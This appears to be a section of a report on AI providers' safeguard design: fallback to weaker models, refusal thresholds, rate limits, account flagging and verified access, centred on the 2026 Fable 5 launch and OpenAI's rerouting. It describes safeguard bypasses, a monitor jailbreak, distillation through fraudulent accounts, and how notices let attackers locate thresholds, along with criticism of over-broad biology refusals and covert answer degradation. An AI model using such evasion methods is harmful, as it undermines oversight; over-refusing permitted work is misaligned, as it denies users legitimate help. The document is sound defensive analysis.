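If a request still looks suspicious after a check, or there is no time to check it, a service can answer with a less capable model instead of refusing. An honest user then loses less from a false alarm, but an attacker also gets an answer, so the choice depends on how much harm the weaker model's answer could do.

### When to refuse outright

Refusal is justified when one answer could do grave harm, nobody could undo that harm, and no weaker model would be safe to offer. If an attacker would need dozens of answers, the service can let a doubtful one through and still interrupt the attack later. If the harm is reversible, the service can act after it learns of its mistake, for example by shutting down the accounts behind a spam campaign. It can't take back instructions for making a virus more contagious. And if a weaker model can answer the harmless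 versions of a question without helping much with the harmful ones, refusing adds little safety and leaves wrongly flagged users without an answer.

A request for ransomware to use against hospitals meets all these conditions. Ransomware locks a victim's files until they pay. One working program could interrupt the care of thousands of patients, and an older model may be able to write much of it. A well-behaved older model would also refuse, so passing the request to it would gain nothing.

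These conditions describe the harm a request would do if the flag were right. The service still has to consider how likely the flag is to be right, because a hospital administrator who asks how ransomware spreads may trigger the same detector.

### How fallback changes the threshold

Let $F_w$ be the harm from giving a harmless user the weaker model's answer, and $L_w$ the harm from the weaker model answering a harmful request. $F$, $L$ and $p$ keep their earlier meanings.

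| Response | If the request is harmful | If it is harmless | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | $L$ | 0 | $pL$ |
| Fall back | $L_w$ | $F_w$ | $pL_w + (1-p)F_w$ |
| Refuse | 0 | $F$ | $(1-p)F$ |

Falling back beats allowing when

$$p > \frac{F_w}{F_w + L - L_w}$$

This is the earlier threshold, $F/(F+L)$, with $F$ replaced by the smaller $F_w$ and $L$ replaced by $L - L_w$, because fallback does not prevent the residual harm $L_w$.

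Suppose a worse answer is a tenth as bad as no answer, so $F_w = 0.1$, and the weaker model has no dangerous capability at all, so $L_w = 0$. With $L$ still at 1,000, the threshold drops from 0.1% to 0.01%, so the service can switch to the weaker model for requests that are a tenth as likely to be harmful.

Falling back beats refusing when

$$p < \frac{F - F_w}{F - F_w + L_w}$$

If $L_w$ is zero, the right-hand side is 1 and refusing is never better. If the weaker model can do some harm, the service should refuse the most suspicious requests. The table shows how quickly the range where fallback is better shrinks in the running example, and the average daily loss if every flag led to a fallback.

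| Harm if the weaker model answers ($L_w$) | Fall back above | Refuse above | Cost of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | never | 11,000 |
| 10 | 0.010% | 8.3% | 11,900 |
| 100 | 0.011% | 0.89% | 20,000 |
| 500 | 0.020% | 0.18% | 56,000 |
| 1,000 | never | 0.10% | 101,000 |

Refusing every flagged request leads to a loss of 20,000 a day, so fallback is better than refusal only if the weaker model can do less than a tenth as much harm as the main one. Sending every flag to the verifier reduces the loss to 14,800 a day, which is better than fallback if $L_w$ is above about 42. If the weaker model is just as dangerous as the main one, fallback is worse than doing nothing, because honest users get poorer answers and attackers can still do as much harm.

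Comparing the two thresholds gives a quick test. Fallback is the best response at some probability only if

$$\frac{F_w}{F} + \frac{L_w}{L} < 1$$

If a worse answer is 30% as bad for honest users as a refusal, and the weaker model can do 80% as much harm as the usual one, the sum is 1.1, and the service should either allow the request or refuse it.

$L_w$ also depends on the weaker model's own safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the Opus models, which answer when Fable 5 doesn't, have safety systems that may block the request again. If a weaker model could do 20% of the harm but its own safeguards stopped 90% of harmful requests, $L_w$ would be 20.

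Fallback is most useful where a miss is so costly that the service wants a very sensitive detector. Take the three detector settings from the previous section, raise $L$ to 10,000 and assume again that the weaker model is harmless:

| Detector's recall | Detector's false-alarm rate | Cost of the day if it refuses | Cost of the day if it falls back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 110,000 | 101,000 |
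| 95% | 1% | 150,000 | 60,000 |
| 99% | 5% | 510,000 | 60,000 |

A service that refuses flagged requests should keep the strictest setting, but one that sends them to a weaker model should choose one of the looser settings, even though the loosest diverts half a million harmless requests a day. If the weaker model could do a tenth as much harm as the main one, however, every total in the last column would rise by at least 90,000, and refusing at the strictest setting would have the lowest total.

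Falling back to a weaker model gains little after a good verifier. With $L$ back at 1,000, the verifier clears 9,800 of the 10,000 daily false alarms, so answering the remaining 200 with a weaker model would save only 180 units a day. That saving disappears if $L_w$ is above about 2. It therefore makes sense to refuse after a careful check and to fall back when the only evidence is a flag from a quick, sensitive detector.

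### The launch of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic chose a weaker model over refusal on a large scale. On June 9, it released one underlying model under two names. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic chose to divert most biology and chemistry requests, whether or not they looked dangerous.

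Anthropic reported at launch that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions. That figure covers all subjects and includes both justified and unjustified fallbacks, so it is a poor guide to what a biologist would experience. A biologist could expect a fallback most of the time.

Anthropic said it chose such broad safeguards because it was no longer certain that its long-standing block on a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough. Well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research, and the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing the viruses that deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models, which were not explicitly trained for the task, outperformed specialised protein models. Anthropic acknowledges that shell assembly is the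 simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the test is better evidence of a growing skill than of an ability to design a weapon.

The other reason was speed, since waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A biologist whose question goes to Opus 4.8 is no worse off than if Fable 5 had not been released, and everyone else gets a better model. But the biologist is much worse off than they would be if Fable 5 had accurate safeguards. Anthropic's argument is persuasive for a launch, but it gets weaker the longer the broad classifiers stay in place.

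Complaints began at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and getting an answer from the weaker model, though the same question soon worked normally. Many researchers reported that Fable 5 would not answer harmless biology questions, according to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

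### The safety margin

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The controls ended on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The company warned that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The drop in fault-diagnosis scores that Mercor measured, described earlier, came after this change.

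In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. $L_w$ was therefore close to $L$ for these requests, so sending them to Opus 4.8 would prevent very little harm unless that model's own safeguards stopped them.

Anthropic's better argument for blocking such requests is what it calls a safety margin. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so only requests that look clearly safe get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

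To show where the margin lies, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
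| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs, responding to an attack | Allow, with some false alarms |

The prohibited activities are much more useful to attackers than to defenders. But high-risk dual-use activities are part of a security professional's daily work, and only context separates a legitimate test from a crime. A detector that reads a single request often can't tell whether the user has permission to attack the system, so training the detector better won't solve this problem alone. Verification programmes, covered in a later section, try to supply that context.

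The safety margin consists mostly of low-risk dual-use requests, with some benign ones. It catches harmful requests whose risk the classifier slightly underestimates, and it makes disguising a request harder. Suppose a disguise lowers the classifier's estimated probability of harm from 5% to 0.5%. A threshold of 1% would miss the disguised request, but a threshold of 0.1% would still catch it.

A small breach of the safeguards may also reach only the margin. Anthropic considers the Amazon technique a breach of this kind because it unlocked routine defensive work and nothing that required a Mythos-class model. On this view, the block is useful mainly because it keeps attackers further from the dangerous requests, rather than because of the harm it prevents directly. The margin gives much less protection against a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic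 said at the end of June that nobody had found one for Fable 5, although at launch it had reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

False alarms in the margin are intentional, so a company should handle complaints about them differently from complaints about detector mistakes. If the detector mistakes a debugging request for an attack, it needs better training data, but if it correctly rates a request as probably harmless and blocks it anyway, the company has to decide whether the threshold is right. Both look the same to the user, so the company has to check the scores to tell which problem it has.

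### The August update

Two months after the launch, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from these rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, fallbacks on biology requests fell by about 85% across its products.

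Everyday health questions, help with reading lab results and biology lessons should now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which is now Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Fable 5 therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Punto Informatico reported that the change cut blocked harmless requests by 85%, but Anthropic's figure covers all biology fallbacks, including those Anthropic still wants. The cut in false alarms may be larger. Suppose the old classifier diverted 1,000 requests, 100 of them dual-use or harmful. If the new one diverts 150 and still catches all 100, harmless diversions fall from 900 to 50, or by 94%.

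But a classifier can also produce fewer fallbacks by missing more harmful requests. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. It also says the classifier had become better at telling the two kinds of request apart, which would mean a better ROC curve and not just a higher threshold on the old one. Readers could judge that claim much more easily if they had the miss rate before and after the change.

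Some valuable research looks dangerous. Anthropic notes that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier can be trained to treat lab results as harmless, but it can't tell from the word "toxin" whether the user is developing a drug.

Later versions have kept the same basic arrangement. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, again describes a single model whose public version has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

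### Matching the response to the hazard

A model can be safe to use as a fallback in one field and too capable in another. Anthropic's current models show this well. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and the equivalent page for Fable set out these responses:

| Flagged request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5 and 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
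| Dual-use biology | No fallback | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Building the most advanced language models | No fallback | Opus 5 answers | An Opus model answers |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Listed among the requests that may fall back |

Opus 5 can handle redirected biology questions because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to significant risk. It can't do the same for offensive cybersecurity, because Opus 5 also redirects those requests to Opus 4.8. A service with only one fallback model would have to use Opus 4.8 for everything, which would give biologists worse answers than Opus 5 would. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same two fallbacks for the newest model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

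A company has to keep reviewing these choices as models improve. Opus 5.5 needed biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's because it was more capable than Opus 5. A company that always fell back to its second-best model could eventually send dangerous requests to a model capable enough to help with them.

Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block attempts to extract their internal reasoning, such as requests to repeat it word for word or write it to an outside file, and don't offer another model instead. These requests don't meet the grave-harm condition, but an honest user loses very little from the refusal, since Claude will still explain its reasoning or answer "why did you do that?" $F$ is therefore already small, and a weaker model would reduce it only slightly. The weaker model could also expose its own reasoning, which the company presumably wants to protect as well.

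Fable's entry may differ because all distillation flags led to Opus 4.8 at launch. Whatever the reason, the same developer responds differently to much the same hazard.

### OpenAI's rerouting

OpenAI had adopted fallback for cybersecurity earlier in 2026, with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cybersecurity skills. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic, but warned that it might sometimes reroute legitimate security work or work unrelated to security. It also planned to replace most account-wide rerouting with checks on single requests.

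Rerouting began before every product had a notice to tell users about it. Developers could see in their API logs which model had answered, and an early version of OpenAI's command-line coding tool displayed a message, but other products did not yet show one. Some users may therefore have judged GPT-5.3-Codex by answers from GPT-5.2.

That arrangement is now out of date. *The June–July 2026 Model Sunset* (Vaughan, 2026) gave August 10, 2026 as the date when OpenAI would shut down GPT-5.2 in its API. But OpenAI still reroutes some requests. The current troubleshooting page for its cybersecurity access programme lists messages that "block, slow, or reroute" a request, including a notice that a fallback model has taken over. The page distinguishes these from refusals by the model itself, which can occur even when no detector has intervened.

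A developer may also receive an API error such as `cyber_policy`. A pipeline can catch this more easily than a refusal from Anthropic's API, which arrives with a success code.

OpenAI also uses a second, automated check, which may delay a response in ChatGPT, Codex or the API, according to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. The response continues if the check clears it, and otherwise the product may withhold it. When the check clears an honest user's request, the user gets the stronger model's answer after a short wait, which is better than getting a weaker model's answer. If the response is withheld, the user gets no answer and would have been better off with the weaker model's.

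With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI added a response to safety flags that keeps the user on the same model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained Astra to refuse more dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This avoids running a separate fallback model, but an attacker who gets past the refusals can still use the dangerous capability. The main security advantage of fallback is that a truly weaker model limits the harm even when its own refusals fail.

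OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the release, OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Both statements can be true because the model's refusals and the detectors around it produce false alarms separately.

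### Telling the user

Users can react to a fallback only if they are told about it. When Fable 5 launched, one class of safeguards gave no notice. When the system detected a request related to developing the most advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, it deliberately made Fable 5's answer less useful. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety and capabilities, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman reports that the company defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms.

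By the day after the launch, Anthropic had announced it would abandon the hidden version. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing by attackers. The company said a hidden safeguard could be narrower and cause very few false alarms, which had allowed it to release the model sooner.

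Switching to a weaker model without notifying the user makes an attacker much slower to find the threshold. With notices, an attacker learns from each one that a request crossed the threshold, and from each normal answer from the main model that it didn't. After enough attempts, they can work out roughly where the threshold lies and stay just below it. The developer then has to lower the threshold to catch them, which causes more false alarms. If the only sign is a slightly worse answer, the attacker has to judge whether the safeguard acted or the main model did badly.

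But a hidden false alarm does more harm than a visible one. A researcher who gets a notice can reword the question or use another company's model. One who gets a secretly weakened answer may spend days on a bad design or publish a benchmark result that doesn't reflect the model's ability. They also can't report the false alarm, so the company loses one of its best ways to find mistakes.

By a rough calculation, a hidden safeguard would have to raise less than a tenth as many false alarms as a visible fallback to be better for honest users. Suppose a hidden safeguard in the invented service wrongly weakened 3,000 answers a day, or 0.03% of all requests. A refused user knows to look elsewhere, so we can count each of these errors as at least as bad as a refusal, or one unit of harm, for a total of 3,000 units. If a visible fallback does 0.1 units of harm per false alarm, it would be worse for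 honest users only if it raised more than 30,000 false alarms a day.

That comparison leaves out everyone whose answers the safeguard never changes. Once users know that the service sometimes secretly weakens answers, they have a reason to doubt any disappointing answer. If that doubt caused a loss of only a ten-thousandth of a unit per request, it would add 1,000 units a day across the service's 10 million requests. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, made the point more forcefully. Understanding AI quotes him as saying that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". His Interconnects newsletter post, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, argues that one misplaced element can discredit an otherwise comprehensive safety policy.

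Making the fallback visible addresses only some of the criticism. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier AI research while restricting others who tried to do the same. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals. Both disagreed with Anthropic about which requests to restrict, and a visible fallback still restricts those requests.

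An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that after the change users "may experience more false positives" while the company refined the classifiers. But by September, Anthropic was listing its classifiers for language-model development, biology and distillation among those with its lowest false-positive rates. Anthropic gives no rates and is comparing these classifiers with its others, so false alarms may still have risen after June. The listing nevertheless suggests that a visible safeguard can become fairly precise within a few months, and that secrecy is at most a temporary substitute for a better detector.

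Secretly recording a flag is easier to justify than secretly degrading an answer. The hidden record gives an attacker nothing to probe, and an honest user still gets the full answer. If a company discloses that it monitors requests and shows a notice whenever it changes an answer, it can keep the exact threshold secret without leaving honest users to wonder which model they are getting.

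## Using an account's history: rate limits, suspension and verified access

The responses described so far each act on a single request. A service also has a record of the account's other requests, which can justify limiting its request rate or suspending it. If users prove who they are, the service may be justified in placing fewer restrictions on their accounts.

### When slowing an account is enough

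A rate limit works against harm that needs many answers, such as copying a model's abilities, for which any single answer is nearly useless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models.

Attackers who probe safeguards also need many tries. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the company's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex and, in about ten hours, developed a jailbreak that worked on 77.8% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 tries at each. If every try had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 0.75%, and an attacker with only ten tries at a request would succeed about 7% of the time. The real figure for ten tries is probably higher because some requests are easier than others, but a limit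 on retries would still have made this attack less successful.

Rate-limiting an account does little to prevent harm when a single answer is enough to enable it. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays a Wall Street Journal report that some users received step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts, but only after those users had received the guides.

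To compare a rate limit with the other responses, let $s$ be the share of the harm that remains after the service slows an account, and $d$ the harm that the delay does to a harmless user. $F$, $L$ and $p$ keep their earlier meanings. The expected cost of slowing the account is $psL + (1-p)d$, so it beats allowing when

$$p > \frac{d}{(1-s)L + d}$$

and beats refusing when

$$p < \frac{F-d}{F-d+sL}$$

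These are the fallback formulas with $d$ in place of $F_w$ and $sL$ in place of $L_w$. With $F = 1$, $L = 1{,}000$ and a delay that is a twentieth as bad as a refusal ($d = 0.05$), the result depends heavily on $s$:

| Share of harm left ($s$) | Slow the account above | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005% | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.006% | 0.47% |
| 0.5 | 0.010% | 0.19% |
| 0.9 | 0.050% | 0.11% |
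| 0.95 | never | 0.10% |

The average flag in the running example has a 0.9% chance of being right. A rate limit would be the better response only if it removed about nine-tenths of the harm.

An attacker who wants 5,000 answers a day but is limited to 1,000 can still collect the same answers by taking five times as long, so $s$ is not necessarily 0.2. The limit reduces the harm only if the answers lose value with time or the company uses the delay to investigate. Both seem plausible for model copying. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. It says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, so speed evidently mattered.

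The same cap affects some harmless users much more than others. Someone who sends 20 requests a day would never notice a limit of 1,000, but a pipeline with 10,000 documents to process would need ten days instead of one.

### Spreading the work over many accounts

An attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. With a cap of 1,000 requests a day, five accounts can send 5,000, and $s$ goes back to 1.

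The model-copying campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each over the whole operation, so a cap of 1,000 a day would not have affected the average account. The companies bought access through proxy services, which resell Claude through large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

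A limit would have to cover all the accounts that appear to belong to the same operation. Anthropic could connect DeepSeek's accounts because they sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. But employees of one company also share a payment card, and students at one university share a network. Grouping accounts wrongly could slow thousands of people for something one of them did.

Anthropic lists several defences against these campaigns, but no rate limit. The list includes detecting coordinated accounts, applying stricter checks to the account types that attackers exploited most, and sharing evidence with other companies.

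### Why a count of flags misleads

An account's history is also useful because weak evidence adds up. One flag may mean very little, while several from the same account may be hard to explain innocently. The obvious rule is to act after a fixed number of flags, say three in a day, but this rule mostly catches busy accounts. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and independent errors, harmless accounts would fare like this:

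| Harmless requests a day | Average false alarms a day | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | about 1 in 900,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.015% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.7% |

An account that sends 1,000 harmless requests a day has a 92% chance of breaking the rule at least once in a month.

The service should compare the number of flags with the number of requests. Nine flags in 1,000 requests are about as unlikely for a harmless account as three in 20. A likelihood ratio makes better use of the evidence by comparing how well two explanations predict the flags. Let $a$ be the share of requests that the detector flags on a harmless account, and $b$ the share on a misused one. After $k$ flags in $n$ requests, the odds that the account is misused are multiplied by

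$$\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-b}{1-a}\right)^{n-k}$$

The first factor raises the odds with each flag, and the second lowers them with each request that passes without one.

Suppose the invented service's 10 million daily requests come from 500,000 accounts that send 20 each. Someone is misusing 100 of these accounts, and on average one in 20 of their requests is harmful, which gives the usual 100 harmful requests a day. The detector catches 90% of those, so $b$ is about 4.6%, while $a$ is 0.1%.

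| Flags in 20 requests | Odds of misuse multiplied by | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.38% |
| 2 | 920 | 16% |
| 3 | 44,000 | 90% |

Three flags in 1,000 requests would instead be strong evidence that the account is not being misused in this way, because a misused account with that much traffic would have about 46.

A service can use these probabilities to respond gradually. If the harm needs many answers and $s$ is 0.2, an account with one flag falls in the range where a rate limit is the best response. After two flags, the service should refuse the flagged requests.

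Suspension needs its own threshold because it also stops future requests. Assume that a week's suspension is 500 times as bad for a harmless user as one refusal, and that a misused account would otherwise send 20 more harmful requests. The detector would stop 18 of those anyway, so suspension prevents only two misses, which together are 2,000 times as bad as one refusal of a harmless user. Suspension is therefore worthwhile when the probability of misuse is above 500/(500 + 2,000), or 20%, which an account reaches at its third flag. But if the attacker can open a new account the same day, suspension prevents almost no misuse, and a harmless user still loses access for a week.

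Only about six of the 100 misused accounts would collect three flags in a day. If the service instead required five flags over ten days, it would find about 95 of them and wrongly suspend only about one harmless account. Nearly every suspension could therefore be correct, even though the detector is right about only one flagged request in 112, provided the company can wait ten days and the detector's errors are independent.

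### When the flags are not independent

But errors aren't independent, because the same harmless work can trigger the detector repeatedly. Suppose 5,000 of the harmless accounts belong to specialists in sensitive subjects, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of their requests. These specialists would produce half of all false alarms. The service would suspend about 4,900 of them for reaching five flags in ten days, along with the 95 misused accounts.

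A recruiter describes this kind of mistake in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's user forum. The recruiter says they pasted in the CVs of candidates for offensive-security jobs, lost their account for "Cyber Abuse" and then lost the appeal. Nobody has confirmed the story or its explanation of the cause. But if the CVs did cause the flags, each new CV could have triggered another flag, and counting the flags would have made the case for abuse look stronger without adding independent evidence.

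One piece of text can also produce several flags if it stays in the conversation. A service should count those flags as one, and do the same when a pipeline keeps sending an identical request.

Attackers can exploit the comparison with total traffic by adding harmless requests. If an attacker hides three harmful requests among every 1,000 requests, three flags in a day multiply the odds of misuse by only about 3.

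Counting only flags that a verifier has confirmed solves much of this. At the error rates in the running example, a harmless account with 1,000 requests a day would collect a confirmed flag only once every 50 days, so three in a day would be strong evidence of misuse, even if they were a tiny share of the account's traffic. Comparing specialists with each other rather than with the whole public would solve some of the rest.

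### OpenAI's account-level responses

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI tracks each account's total risk over time because it considers serious cyber risk easier to assess over whole operations than in single actions. It also records strikes and sends some cases to experts. When its monitor flags a session, OpenAI uses automated analysis to assess more closely how much harm the account is likely to cause and what the user appears to intend, and people review certain high-risk cases. OpenAI may then warn the user, restrict access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

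The review is important because the monitor is often wrong about hard cases. On a test set of past misses and borderline requests, 37.1% of its flags on users' prompts and 24.1% of its flags on the model's responses were correct. OpenAI built the set to be difficult, so these figures don't measure the monitor's precision on live traffic, but they are a good reason not to ban anyone based on its flags alone.

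OpenAI also moved some accounts to the weaker GPT-5.2. Unlike rerouting single requests, this could affect a developer's ordinary programming if their earlier work had looked suspicious. The developer could regain the stronger model by joining OpenAI's verification programme. OpenAI acknowledged that verification wouldn't suit everyone, so it planned to move to single-request checks.

With GPT-5.6 in mid-2026, OpenAI introduced a milder account-wide measure. If an account sent many requests that looked risky, OpenAI could run extra checks on all its requests to the larger GPT-5.6 models, including those unrelated to security or biology. The checks were temporary, but new risky activity extended them. If each check took two seconds, a pipeline making 1,000 calls one after another would take about 33 minutes longer. OpenAI's later description covers only checks on particular requests. The company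 may have dropped the account-wide checks or just stopped describing them.

Companies that use OpenAI's models through its API face stricter rules. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 or a later model first receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

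According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation whose suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds loses access to OpenAI's specialised cyber models for seven days. It receives errors during that time, but can appeal if it needs access sooner.

### Keeping one user from costing everyone access

A company that builds a product on someone else's model may have thousands of users behind one account. If one of them misuses the product, the model's developer could cut off everyone.

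OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends sending a safety identifier with each request to avoid this. The identifier is a stable code for one end user, made by scrambling a username or email address so that OpenAI doesn't receive the original. OpenAI may then restrict only the user concerned, after warnings and human review, where it might otherwise restrict the whole organisation.

Identifiers also help with false alarms, which can make a large company look like a major source of misuse when they are counted together. A company with 10,000 harmless users who each send 20 requests a day would collect about 200 false alarms daily at a rate of 0.1%. If the errors are independent, a single user would get three or more in one day only about once every three months across the whole company.

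Other developers accept similar codes. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, which documents a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists fields for OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. It recommends a session code for users who haven't signed in. This protects the customer's other users but does little to stop an offender, who can start a new session.

The customer also creates the identifiers, so a dishonest customer could invent a new "user" for every few requests. To guard against this, OpenAI warns that repeated violations can still lead it to cut off the whole organisation's access. It also asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

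When OpenAI is confident that it has found a violation in biology or chemistry, it may block an identifier completely, and it says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". A complete block requires much stronger evidence than a seven-day restriction because the company can't undo a mistaken block.

### Trust signals and charges for refusals

Anthropic says it is refining its safeguards partly by "factoring in a range of account trust signals", but doesn't say what the signals are or how much they count. A trust signal changes the prior odds of harm, meaning the odds before the detector has scored anything. A long record of harmless use could lower those odds, and a payment card shared with banned accounts could raise them.

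Anthropic also charges for some refused requests. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, it charges for a request blocked before the model has produced any output if the block comes from the classifiers for biology, distillation or the development of advanced language models, but not if it comes from the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards and applies where its classifiers' false-positive rates are lowest.

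Unlike a rate limit, a charge for each refused request can't be avoided by opening more accounts. At one cent each, 100,000 refused requests would cost an attacker \$1,000, whether from one account or 20,000. One false alarm would cost an honest user a cent. The charge wouldn't deter a well-funded company, and a harmless pipeline stuck in a retry loop could run up a large bill. Charging only where false alarms are rare makes sense because honest users then pay a smaller share of the total.

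Under the published rules described here, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responds to a flagged request or account only by lowering the account's rate limit. The closest measure is a delay that OpenAI calls an "initial, lower-consequence intervention", in which the user sees no text until an extra check has passed but can still send as many requests as before. Both companies have ordinary usage limits, which apply whether or not anyone has raised a flag. They may also slow suspicious accounts without saying so, and other developers may do it openly.

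A check delays the user about as long as a rate limit does, but it gives the company more information and can stop a single dangerous answer. A rate limit is still useful when the verifier is overloaded, or when each answer is harmless and only the quantity is suspicious.

### How verification changes what a flag means

So far, an account's history has mostly been a reason to treat it more strictly, but verified access uses the same reasoning to treat accounts less strictly. If identity checks make misuse rarer in a group, the same flag is more likely to be a false alarm in that group and justifies a milder response.

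Suppose one in 1,000 requests from the general public about attacking computer systems is harmful, and the detector catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. A flagged request then has a 1.8% chance of being harmful, far above the 0.1% at which refusing becomes better than allowing. If only one in 100,000 such requests from verified professionals is harmful, the chance after a flag is about 0.018%, so the service should allow the request or give it a quick second check.

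Verification lowers $p$ but not $L$. If a miss were 100 times as bad, the threshold for refusing would fall to 0.001%, and the service should refuse even the professional's flagged request if it had no way to check it. This is a reason for a programme to keep some prohibitions in place for everyone, including verified users.

Verification also changes what a flag means for everyone outside the programme. In the earlier example, 5,000 harmless specialists looked much like the misused accounts, so only about 2% of the accounts with five flags were misused. If 4,000 of the specialists verified themselves and the service judged them separately, about 9% of the remaining accounts with five flags would be misused. The service could then justify treating unverified users more harshly, including honest specialists who can't or won't verify.

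### OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from either a defender or an attacker. Logged-in users had the advanced capabilities by default, but those who often used the riskiest dual-use functions had to verify their identity to keep access. Verified users who often sought clearly harmful help could still lose access.

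The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, while the more capable Astra keeps its standard safeguards. Red, which requires separate approval, also reduces refusals on Astra and gives access to the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, the strongest specialised model, requires a further approval. Each approval covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product.

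Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels:

| Level | Work it permits | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
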